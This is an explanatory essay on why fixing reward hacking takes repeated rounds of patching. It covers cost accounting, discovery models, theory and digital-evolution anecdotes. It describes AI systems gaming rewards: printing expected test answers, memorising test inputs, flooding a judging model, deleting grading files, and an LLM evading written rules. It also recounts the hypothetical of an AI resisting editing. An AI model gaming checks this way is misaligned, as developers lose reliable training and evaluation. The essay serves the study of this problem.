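# The engineering cost of iteratively patching reward functions and training environments

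## The cycle of finding and fixing unintended solutions

In machine learning, patching a reward function means changing the rule that scores a system during training, because the system has learned to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The designers change the rule or the software around it, train the system again, and check the result. Often the new version has a loophole too, and they repeat the process. The problem has appeared in evolutionary robotics, game-playing programs, simulated robots and, since 2024, the coding exercises that AI companies use to train language models. Practitioners often say that closing such loopholes takes most of their effort, but testing that claim would require data on their working hours.

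Most of these cases involve reinforcement learning. A system attempts something, a program gives the attempt a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The **reward function** is the rule that determines the score. In evolutionary computation, where candidate programs or robot designs compete to reproduce, it is called a fitness function. The **environment** is everything the system acts on while it trains, such as a physics simulator, a video game or, for a language model that writes code, a software container with files and tools. A **task** is one assignment within an environment and consists of an instruction and a **verifier**. The verifier is the program, test suite or judging model that checks whether the system followed the instruction. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

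These terms are used loosely. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building startups, call the verifier a "grader" and note that in traditional reinforcement learning, the reward function counts as part of the environment.

### How an exploit arises

In a hypothetical coding task, the system must write a program that converts Roman numerals into ordinary numbers. The verifier runs three tests, which the system can read. IV must give 4, IX must give 9, and XL must give 40. A program that passes all three earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. The system could write a real converter, or it could write three lines that each print the expected answer to one test. The three-line program would earn the same reward, even though it can't convert any other numeral.

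The three-line program is an **exploit**, a way to earn high reward without doing the intended task. **Reward hacking** is a trained system's use of exploits. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defined it as getting more reward than intended through loopholes in the process that sets the reward. The learning algorithm is working correctly; DeepMind (2020) placed the fault in the task specification. A better algorithm may only find the loophole sooner. Training then entrenches the exploit because, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, an update reinforces whatever satisfied the reward, whether it was an exploit or a real solution. If one rollout in fifty contains the three-line program and the other forty-nine fail, the system learns the three-line program.

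*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for single features, and held back a second set of tests that combine those features. It used the gap between the two pass rates as its measure of reward hacking. One supposed compiler turned out to be a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. A gap can also come from ordinary bugs that appear only when features are combined, so somebody still has to inspect the program to find the cause.

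*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, points out that a systematic wrong pass is exploitable only if the system in training can reach the behaviour that triggers it. Suppose the Roman-numeral verifier also passed any program containing one particular string of forty characters. A system that never produces the string would gain nothing from this flaw. Designers therefore cannot tell which holes will be exploited by reading the verifier alone. They also have to observe what the system does during training.

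### One round

Suppose training on the Roman-numeral task has run overnight and the average reward has climbed from 0.1 to 0.95. A converter and a lookup table would both produce that curve. This is why PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends watching the agent itself, which can reveal a bug or an exploit that learning curves hide. **Detection** used to depend on people reading rollouts or watching recordings, and partly still does. Developers of language models now hand much of the reading to other models. In the procedure Xiaomi describes in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent then works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt and compares its judgement with the reward. If the auditor considers a passing attempt wrong, the tests may have a gap; if it considers a failing attempt right, the tests may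 be too strict or there may have been a fault in execution. Such audits replace some human labour with computing, though the flagged tasks still need further review.

**Diagnosis** mostly takes people's time. In the example, the engineers must decide whether the exploit works because the system can read the tests or because there are only three of them, since the fixes differ. They then write a **patch**, a change to the reward function, verifier or environment meant to stop the exploit from earning reward. Here the patch might hide the tests and draw a hundred random numerals for each rollout, and it may take an hour to write.

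Validating the fix takes longer. It requires showing that the old exploit now fails and that legitimate solutions still pass. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, attacked its own verifiers with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work. It added a new check for every attack that succeeded and ran that check against both the attack and the reference solutions. In one attack, a program that stored its earlier outputs made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the input on every timed call.

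A reference solution is only one of many legitimate answers, however, and a patch can accept it while rejecting others. Suppose an engineer responds to the three-line program by banning stored tables of answers. A correct converter may well contain a table, since it needs to know that I is 1, V is 5, X is 10 and so on. The ban is an **over-tight patch**, one that also rejects legitimate solutions. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, writes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that a model learns both from false positives, which reward wrong solutions, and from false negatives, which penalise right ones.

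Tests are often too strict even when nobody has patched them. *Multi-step SWE* cites an OpenAI annotation effort on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software repairs, in which reviewers flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that may reject valid solutions. Programmers wrote those tests for their own projects, so the figure doesn't measure how often patches are too strict, but it suggests that a quick extra check has a fair chance of being wrong.

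Retraining is the last step of each round. The engineers restart training from the beginning, or from a copy of the system saved before the exploit took hold. This step uses most of the computing, and people mainly wait or work on something else while it runs.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software assistants, documents one such cycle. Its developers used the verifier as a reward function in training, and on search tasks the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings of code. The messages contained no answer, but they overwhelmed the language model that judged them, which accepted them. The developers added a check on message style, which prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments. They also compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on 450 rollouts and found a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. If success is the positive class, as is usual,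 about one in a hundred acceptances was wrong, and the verifier rejected about one in twenty real successes. The account of the exploit does not include the hours people spent labelling or the machine time used for the follow-up experiments.

Engineers can also deliberately search for exploits before or during training, which is known as **hardening**. Xiaomi's team ran a "hack agent" on its prepared environments, fixed the weaknesses it found and ran it again. Repeat runs kept exposing new weaknesses, and the team continued until the agent found none. The team still audited during training, because a model may find shortcuts that the agent missed as training changes its behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had warned a decade earlier that very careful engineering might avoid some reward hacking but could not be expected to catch every bug.

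### The cost as a sum

The cost of the cycle is what each round takes, added up, plus whatever the patches spoil:

$$C = \sum_{r=1}^{R} (D_r + G_r + P_r + V_r + T_r) + L$$

Here $R$ is the number of rounds. The costs in round $r$ are $D_r$ for detection, $G_r$ for diagnosis, $P_r$ for the patch, $V_r$ for validation and $T_r$ for retraining. $L$ is the loss from over-tight patches. Each of the five costs includes labour and computing, which are best kept separate until prices for both are available.

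A hypothetical project goes through six rounds, each taking four engineer-days and 200 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one training processor).

| Step | Engineer-days per round | GPU-hours per round | Engineer-days, six rounds | GPU-hours, six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Patch | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Validation | 1 | 30 | 6 | 180 |
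| Retraining | 0.5 | 150 | 3 | 900 |
| Total | 4 | 200 | 24 | 1,200 |

The six rounds take 24 engineer-days and 1,200 GPU-hours in total. On these numbers, the patches account for an eighth of the labour, so counting the lines of code changed would miss most of the labour. Retraining accounts for another eighth of the labour and three quarters of the computing. Whether labour or computing matters more depends on the project. For example, in *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) put the whole training of a small email assistant at one engineering week and about 80 dollars of GPU time.

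$L$ is harder to estimate. Suppose the sixth patch rejects 5% of correct programs, and the final run contains 4,000 correct rollouts. Then 200 of them score zero, and the compute used to produce them trains the system to avoid correct answers. The resulting system is weaker, but timesheets don't include that loss.

Designers can also delete a task instead of repairing it. Reflection, which trains openly released language models, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it removed tasks when a training run revealed new reward hacks, and that its pool of tasks shrank over time. Deleting a task costs almost nothing, but the developer loses a task it had paid to build or buy, and $L$ should also include that loss.

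A retraining run counts in full toward $T_r$ only if it happens because of the exploit. If the team would have run the next experiment anyway, for instance to try a larger model, that run can include the patch, and $T_r$ should be close to zero.

### Ordinary bugs, and getting a system to learn

Two other kinds of work happen during the same weeks, and anecdotes often don't separate them from fixing exploits. One is fixing ordinary bugs. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W draws on her work on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models to list faults that she keeps seeing. A simulated customer database returns stale data, a timeout silently yields a default value, or leftovers from one rollout leak into the next. Any of these can ruin a training run without an exploit. But her list also includes a coding agent that hard-codes the expected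 test outputs, which is reward hacking. Grouping these faults makes sense for someone who wants working environments, since they all produce bad data, but it doesn't show how much of the work went into fixing exploits.

The other is getting the system to learn at all. It learns nothing from a task on which every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds, because common training algorithms compare better attempts with worse ones. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Reaching that point may require easier tasks, changes to the algorithm, or **reward shaping**, which adds intermediate rewards where final success is rare. This can take a lot of time. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* tells readers to expect to get stuck for several weeks at a time, and these delays can happen even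 when the system finds no exploits.

In the Roman-numeral task, bugs, learning problems and exploits are easy to tell apart. It is a bug if the container lacks the software to run any program, a learning problem if the system never passes because it is too weak to write a converter, and an exploit if the three-line program passes. The categories are harder to separate in real projects. A patch that is too strict lowers the pass rate and makes a task look too hard. A shaping reward for any program that runs without an error also rewards programs that convert nothing, so an attempt to help the system learn creates a loophole.

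Detection also serves all three at once. After each round of experiments, Reflection's team analysed rollouts to see whether faults in the tasks explained the agent's successes or failures. For software tasks with no successful solution, judging models checked whether the cause was genuine difficulty, unclear requirements, a broken environment or a grading failure. Other judges checked the successes for exploited gaps in the tests. The cost of this analysis is shared, so any way of dividing it is partly a convention. One workable convention is to classify hours by what the analysis found, counting them as exploit work when they were spent finding or stopping behaviour that earned undeserved reward.

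### The claim and what would establish it

The claim is that ruling out unintended solutions takes up most of the experimental effort. Milder versions are easier to find in print. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* conjectures that correcting reward functions by hand is slow, ad hoc and dependent on expertise. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that checking against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Both remarks are believable, but they could be true whether finding and fixing exploits takes a tenth of a project's time or nine tenths.

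Saying that exploit work "dominates" should mean that it takes more than half of the hours. On a weaker reading, it is only the largest single item, which could be true at 30%. Both readings are about a share of the total hours, so checking either one requires knowing that total. The 24 engineer-days in the invented example would be 60% of a 40-day project but 20% of a 120-day one.

To measure how much engineering time this cycle takes, people would have to log their hours as they worked, with separate entries for exploits, ordinary bugs, getting the system to learn, and other work such as designing algorithms, writing new tasks and analysing results. They would also need a separate log of computing use. The projects would have to be selected before anyone knew how they would turn out, because people write up the ones with spectacular exploits. Counts of exploits or rounds of fixes are much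 easier to get, but they can be converted into time only if someone also knows how long a round took.

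## Theory: why one fix is seldom enough

If designers could write a reward function that was safe to maximise at the first attempt, nobody would need to patch it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. They compared a true reward function, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is what the designers managed to write down. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value $J$ under a reward function is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions are **hackable** if they rank some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, in opposite orders:

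$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are **unhackable**, and a change of policy that raises the proxy's value can never lower the true value.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. As long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, the two reward functions are unhackable, because cleaning one more rewarded room is worth at least as much to the owner as cleaning the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would prefer the two rooms.

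The good proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A always cleans the attic and nothing else, which is worth 1 on the proxy and 1 to the owner. Policy B cleans the bedroom nine times in ten and the kitchen every time, which is worth 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 to the owner. Policy A scores higher on the proxy, even though policy B is worth more to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. On the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

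$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. If behaviour can vary smoothly in every direction, and the two reward functions really do differ, then some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

A finite set of policies may exclude the change that would reverse the ranking. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any finite set, a true reward function always has at least one unhackable proxy that differs from it and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later made explicit their proof's assumption that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Keeping only the policies that score nearly the best, or those that act almost deterministically, doesn't help, because both sets still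 allow small changes in every direction. The 2026 paper also extended the impossibility result to simulators that misrepresent the real world, and found no matching guarantee for finite sets in that setting. Patching the simulator is therefore not a general solution.

These results don't show how many patches a reward function will need. Skalse and colleagues cautioned that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem establishes that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but a training run may never come near either of them. The definition also counts harmless cases. A dishwashing robot that happened to solve climate change would score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, but training it to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce that behavior. A trivial reversal in ranking also makes a pair of reward functions hackable, just as a disastrous one does. A reward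 function can therefore still be hackable after a hundred patches, even if no training run would ever find the remaining flaws.

A few corrections may be enough in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested an automatic repair method, guided by simulated human preferences, in four simulated environments. After two updates to the reward function, the method performed much better than every rival method in three of the four. In the insulin-dosing environment, however, performance eventually deteriorated when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair.

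### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why a patched exploit tends to come back in a slightly different form. In its example, an AI's goal is human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the prohibited list. It then plans to research a drug that isn't on the list, build a separate machine to administer heroin, pay humans to administer it, and advertise heroin for voluntary use. The programmers penalise each of these plans. The AI goes back to helping with the garbage and seems to be safe, until it is capable enough to resist editing and thinks of altering human brains to produce their own opiates.

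In round $i$, the AI maximises a utility function $U_i$ (its measure of how good an outcome is) and chooses an option $X_i$ that the programmers dislike. They add a penalty $P_i$, which gives a new function $U_{i+1}$. Behaviour looks acceptable until the AI's range of options widens. Then the best option under $U_{i+1}$ is $X_{i+1}$, which resembles $X_i$ but differs just enough to avoid the penalty. The two are similar because $X_i$ ranked first for having properties that the utility function rewards, and the penalty ruled out $X_i$ without changing the reward for those properties.

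Arbital lists three preconditions for needing repeated patches. The system must search for whatever satisfies its criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe every option similar to a banned one, and the designers must lack an exact test of what they value. Noughts and crosses is too simple to meet the second condition, since a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square for one that serves the same purpose. Chess is rich enough, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't have to keep patching its criterion for good play.

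The Roman-numeral task from the previous section meets all three conditions as long as the system can read the tests. If the designers ban programs that print stored answers, a program could still produce 4, 9 and 40 by computing three pointless sums. Drawing a hundred hidden numerals for each rollout works better because a short list of answers, whether stored or computed, would no longer earn the reward.

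In the comments on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of the reasoning but doubted its relevance. He thought reasonable people would not build an advanced AI to maximise one quantity minus a list of ad hoc penalties, since the design "looks totally doomed". He may be right about the systems he had in mind, but developers of today's training environments do add checks one at a time, so his objection does little to weaken the argument as a forecast of their workload.

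Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, observed something close to the predicted pattern. They trained a language model to score well under simulated regulations and added a written rule to close each loophole it successfully used. In five of the simulations, they extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The model reached its best score early in most of these, but it kept finding new loopholes to the end. Its later outputs often reused the old mechanism and adapted it to the wording of the patch, as in the simulations of drug patents and credit cards. The model could read every patch in its prompt, which probably made evasion easier than it would be against a hidden verifier. The outcomes were also simulated by other language models.

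### A model of discovery

A simple probability model gives the rate at which exploits turn up, which the argument from neighbours does not. It needs only a list of exploits and the chance of finding each one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same idea to fuzzing, which means testing a program by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. It treats the program's behaviours as species and the fuzzer as an ecologist catching insects in a forest. Rare species take many more samples to find than common ones.

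Suppose that each training run has probability $p_i$ of revealing exploit $i$, that runs are independent, and that the designers patch every exploit they see. Exploit $i$ is still open after $n$ runs only if all $n$ missed it, which has probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The next run then finds it with probability $p_i$. Adding up over all the exploits gives the expected number of discoveries in the next run:

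$$E_{n+1} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

A hypothetical environment has ten common exploits, each with a probability of 0.2, and a hundred rare ones, each with a probability of 0.002.

| Runs completed | Expected finds next run: common | Expected finds next run: rare | Total | Exploits still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 2.200 | 110 |
| 5 | 0.655 | 0.198 | 0.853 | 102 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.215 | 96 |
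| 120 | 0.000 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 79 |

The expected number of exploits found per run drops from 2.2 to about 0.22 over the first 20 runs, then only to about 0.16 over the next hundred. The early runs eliminate the common exploits but few of the rare ones. If a run takes 200 GPU-hours, finding an exploit takes about 90 GPU-hours at the start and nearly 1,300 after 120 runs.

A clean run is also weaker evidence than it seems. After 20 runs there is about an 81% chance that the next one reveals nothing new, although some 96 exploits are still open. Three clean runs in a row are slightly more likely than not. Removing every exploit takes a lot of work when many of them are rare, but a team that stopped after three clean runs would be making a reasonable decision if its final training run were of the same kind, because that run would probably miss the rare exploits too.

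Böhme's framework uses the Good-Turing estimator to estimate the remaining risk without knowing any of the probabilities. The estimator divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of samples. If a team inspected 10,000 rollouts from a fixed system and found five exploits that each appeared in only one rollout, it would estimate the chance that the next rollout contains an unseen exploit at about 5 in 10,000.

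### The same long tail in software testing

Software engineers met this pattern decades ago. The chance that bug $i$ survives $t$ random tests falls exponentially, as $e^{-E_i t}$, where $E_i$ is the share of tests that trigger it. Large systems improve much more slowly. In the bug histories of IBM's mainframe operating systems, the chance of failure on the $t$-th test fell only as $k/t$, for some constant $k$. *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) showed how the exponential curves of many separate bugs can add up to this slower one.

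After $t$ tests, most bugs that appear much more often than once in $t$ tests have been fixed, while much rarer ones hardly ever cause a failure. The remaining failures come mostly from bugs with odds of around one in $t$, and a large system has some of those whatever the value of $t$. Under the $k/t$ rule, each doubling of the number of tests uncovers about the same number of bugs, so going from 1,000 tests to 2,000 finds roughly as many as going from 100 to 200. The invented environment has only two levels of rarity, so its tail stays nearly flat for a while and then drops. A real environment would probably have bugs with a range of probabilities and look more like the $k/t$ curve. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) reported that the effort needed to find further vulnerabilities grows exponentially, based on more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost three hundred programs.

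The shape of the tail also depends on who is searching. Brady and colleagues noted that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, yet a new tester who takes over the "tested" software often finds important bugs quickly. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled the discovery rate as a power law, in which a larger exponent means that flaws run out sooner. Simple random fuzzers had exponents between 2 and 4, while bug bounty participants had a collective exponent of about 0.4. In the paper's projections, the fuzzers found nothing more after a few months, but more creative searchers were still finding flaws ten years later.

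### Where the assumptions fail

Böhme's statistics require the probabilities to stay roughly constant during the search, though his estimators also performed well with an adaptive fuzzer. Reinforcement learning adapts much more strongly, and an exploit that already earns full reward can hide others because the system gains nothing by looking further. When the designers patch that exploit, the chance of finding its neighbours rises, as the argument from neighbours implies. The simple model leaves out this effect, so it probably understates the number of later rounds.

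Replacing the system with a stronger one could raise all the probabilities. Suppose that after 120 runs a new system is ten times as likely to find each rare exploit, so that 0.002 becomes 0.02. The expected number of finds in the next run rises from 0.16 to about 1.6, most of the way back to its level at the start of the project. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, cites one comparison consistent with this. On a tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks at a rate of 0.6%, against 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant trained further with reinforcement learning. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, and this one covers only one model family. Some of the probabilities could also fall, because a stronger system may honestly solve a task that a weaker one could pass only by cheating.

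Patches can also create exploits. If a fraction $q$ of patches each open one new exploit, designers who start with $N$ exploits need $N/(1-q)$ patches on average to fix everything. Brady and colleagues mention a published correction of this kind, in which each repair removes a net 0.85 of a bug. At that rate the 110 invented exploits would need about 129 patches, and if half of all patches opened a new exploit, they would need 220. We can't always estimate $q$ from measured repair loops. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary beat 247 of 293 scoring rubrics after their first patch, but some of those exploits may have existed before the patch.

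Patching takes less work when exploits share causes. Suppose the hundred rare exploits come from five underlying faults, with twenty exploits each, and finding any one exploit leads the designers to the fault behind it. After 120 runs, the designers would expect to find about 0.002 new faults in the next run, compared with 0.16 new exploits if each exploit needed its own patch.

Some real exploits do share causes. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applied a set of general protections across its tasks, and the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% while task success stayed about the same (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Stronger separation between the system and its evaluation had the largest individual effect, followed by reduced access to files. Reflection took similar measures when training its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The company graded submissions in a separate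 environment, so that changes the system made to its own workspace could not carry over directly into the verifier. It also removed the history of later code changes from its repository images, since that history could have exposed the reference solution.

How much work this saves depends on which exploits are left. When Liu and colleagues pooled their patches, many seemingly independent loopholes found by an evolutionary prompt search disappeared quickly, but those found by reinforcement learning lasted much longer. Fixing shared causes may therefore remove the easy exploits with little work and leave the ones that need individual fixes.

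### Predictions that evidence can check

Within a project, if the system and its tasks stay the same, each new exploit should take more runs to find than the last. A team could check this by logging the date of every exploit, as long as it kept looking equally hard throughout. Otherwise, a falling count of new exploits could mean only that people had stopped reading rollouts.

Patching costs should rise again when developers put a stronger system in an old environment. If they upgrade their systems often, patching could remain a regular expense even though it brings diminishing returns within each environment. The cleanest test would be to run the old and new systems on the same tasks with the same verifiers and count the exploits that only the new one finds. If the new system finds few such exploits, most of the patching cost comes from originally building the environment.

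Tasks that share code should take less work to protect. A thousand tasks that run in one kind of container and use one verifier should need far fewer patches per task than a thousand with separately written tests. Sharing code should save the most work on exploits that tamper with files or the grading process, and the least on gaps in the tests, because each task needs its own tests.

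## Case reports from evolutionary robotics and digital evolution

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated robots were already patching exploits in the early 1990s, but for years they shared the stories mainly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recorded some of them. Its organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. The contributors of the published anecdotes became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

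Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four categories. Two cover welcome surprises: solutions better than the experimenters had thought possible, and results that resemble biology. The other two cover exploits. With a **misspecified fitness function**, the score rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted. In **unintended debugging**, evolution exploits a bug in the simulator or the hardware. Simulator bugs can be harder to fix because they may sit in code that somebody else wrote, whereas a designer can sometimes correct a score by rewriting one formula. The developers of the video game NERO, for example, found that their evolving robots could wiggle up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine they were using.

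### Exploits and their patches

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it sometimes also produced a tall, motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as well. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without any jump. Both exploits depended on a very tall body. The published anecdote ends without a final fix.

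Karl Sims had a similar problem in 1994, when he scored virtual creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims then let each creature settle at the start of the simulation before counting its movement. This removed the energy that the exploit depended on, whereas Krcah's patch changed only the measurement, so tall creatures could still gain from falling. Lehman and colleagues record no further exploit of Sims's walking score. Sims also had to repair his simulator, because some swimming creatures gained speed from numerical errors by twitching small body parts, and some jumping creatures launched themselves by knocking two of their own corners together.

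Charles Ofria used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete, to study how organisms withstand high mutation rates. The study required him to stop the programs from evolving faster replication, which took two patches. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so the test never measured their true speed.

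He then gave the test the same random distribution of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because programs evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test and could then replicate faster in the main population. He solved the problem with a second patch, which tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

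The clearest example of a simulator flaw occurred when Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to move across the ground. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps before the simulator registered a collision. The physics engine then pushed them back out, and the added energy made the robots vibrate and drift along quickly. Cheney's team patched the simulator by increasing damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size, and changing how the time step was calculated. Lehman and colleagues mention no later exploit. The size limit may also have excluded tiny robots that moved without exploiting the flaw, which would make it an over-tight patch.

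William Punch and a group of physicists had less success searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon, and used the physicists' own well-vetted energy model as the fitness function. Evolution achieved excellent scores by placing every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model to forbid this, the next run achieved excellent scores by violating a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. The largest loss was probably the abandoned project, which a record of hours spent patching would not include.

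GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, is the closest match to today's coding environments. It scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with target files, and one candidate deleted the files, so it and the other candidates received perfect scores. When a different project limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Each time, the researchers changed the score or banned the behaviour, and they eventually got working repairs.

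### How much weight the anecdotes can bear

Lehman and colleagues describe a patch in nine cases across the two categories, if GenProg counts as one case and Sims's walking score and physics bugs as two. In three of the nine (Krcah's, Ofria's and Punch's), a new exploit clearly followed the first patch, so one fix may not be enough. But one third isn't a usable estimate of how often first patches fail. A second exploit makes a better story, so people may have been more likely to submit such cases and the organisers more likely to choose them. Some of the other accounts are also too short to show how many attempts the fix took.

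None of the nine includes a figure for the hours spent. The closest indication of effort is the wording, which says that researchers solved one problem "easily" and others "eventually". One anecdote does report lost time. When Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving a controller for a simulated robot arm, a change to the simulator made evolution take five times as long, because an ordinary bug had disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution had found a way to swing the arm round by inertia, so the task still got done, but slowly. The delay did not come from blocking an exploit, though someone recalling the project years later might well count it as if it had.

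The collection can't show how common exploits are either, because the call asked for surprises. Researchers whose first fitness function worked had no reason to reply, and the number of such projects is unknown. Many dull exploits are probably missing as well, because researchers tend to fix them and move on. According to Lehman and colleagues, such events rarely reach ordinary papers because surprise seems too subjective for scientific writing, the exploit usually has little to do with the research question, and authors by convention report only their final, successful experiments. Readers would therefore underestimate the number of failed fitness functions from the literature, and might overestimate it from the anecdotes alone.

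The co-authors think that a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". This compares kinds of surprise and doesn't measure hours of work. They also report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still get comical results when they start on a new simulation. Common exploits should turn up at that stage if the rest are rare. The co-authors suggest surveying researchers on how often they are surprised, but estimating engineering effort would also require asking about hours.

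### The price of an accurate simulator

Evolving controllers on real robots avoids simulator bugs, but it is slow. A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, recounts an argument by Mataric and Cliff (1996), who pointed out that the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, took 65 hours to evolve collision-free navigation over 100 generations of 39 minutes each. Harder behaviours might need thousands or millions of generations. Real robots also need power, have to be put back at the start of every trial, and break down.

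Mataric and Cliff argued that simulations may not keep the advantage of running faster than real time. If evolved behaviour transfers to the real robot only from a carefully validated simulation, more complicated robots and behaviours will need more complicated simulations. These could become too slow to keep this advantage, or so hard to design that building them takes more time than the faster evolution saves.

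The argument comes down to simple accounting. Let $B$ be the time needed to build and repair the simulator, $s$ the time for one evolutionary run in simulation, and $r$ the time for the same run on a real robot. Over $n$ runs, the simulator saves time only if

$$B + ns < nr, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{B}{r-s}$$

as long as $s$ is smaller than $r$. Suppose a simulator takes 300 hours to build and completes in 5 hours a run that would take 65 hours on the robot. It breaks even after five runs. If the team then spends another 300 hours repairing bugs that evolution has exploited, it needs ten. Mataric and Cliff's two worries are that $s$ will approach $r$ and that $B$ will grow too large.

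These hours aren't all alike, since $B$ is mostly skilled labour, while a robot can in principle run unattended, though in practice someone may have to watch it. When Jakobi tested a controller on a robot suspended from a gantry at Sussex University, the mechanism jammed and the software crashed often enough that somebody had to stay throughout to restart it. Mataric and Cliff forecast how costs will scale, but they don't measure how long anyone spent on a simulator.

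### Minimal simulations

Jakobi replied that a simulation can be crude as long as selection doesn't favour controllers that rely on the crude parts. The designer first models a **base set**, the few interactions between robot and world that are enough for the desired behaviour. Everything else the simulation needs to run is an **implementation aspect**, which may have no counterpart in reality. The designer varies the implementation aspects randomly between trials and averages each controller's score over several trials. A controller that relies on an implementation aspect will do well in some trials and badly in others, so it should score lower on average than one that relies only on the base set. The designer also varies the base set slightly, because the model of it is bound to be inaccurate too.

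The variation has to occur between trials. In every trial of an earlier experiment, Jakobi and colleagues added more sensor and motor noise than a real robot has. Evolution produced controllers that used the noise itself and failed on the real robot. Constant noise is a dependable feature of the simulator, so evolution can exploit it.

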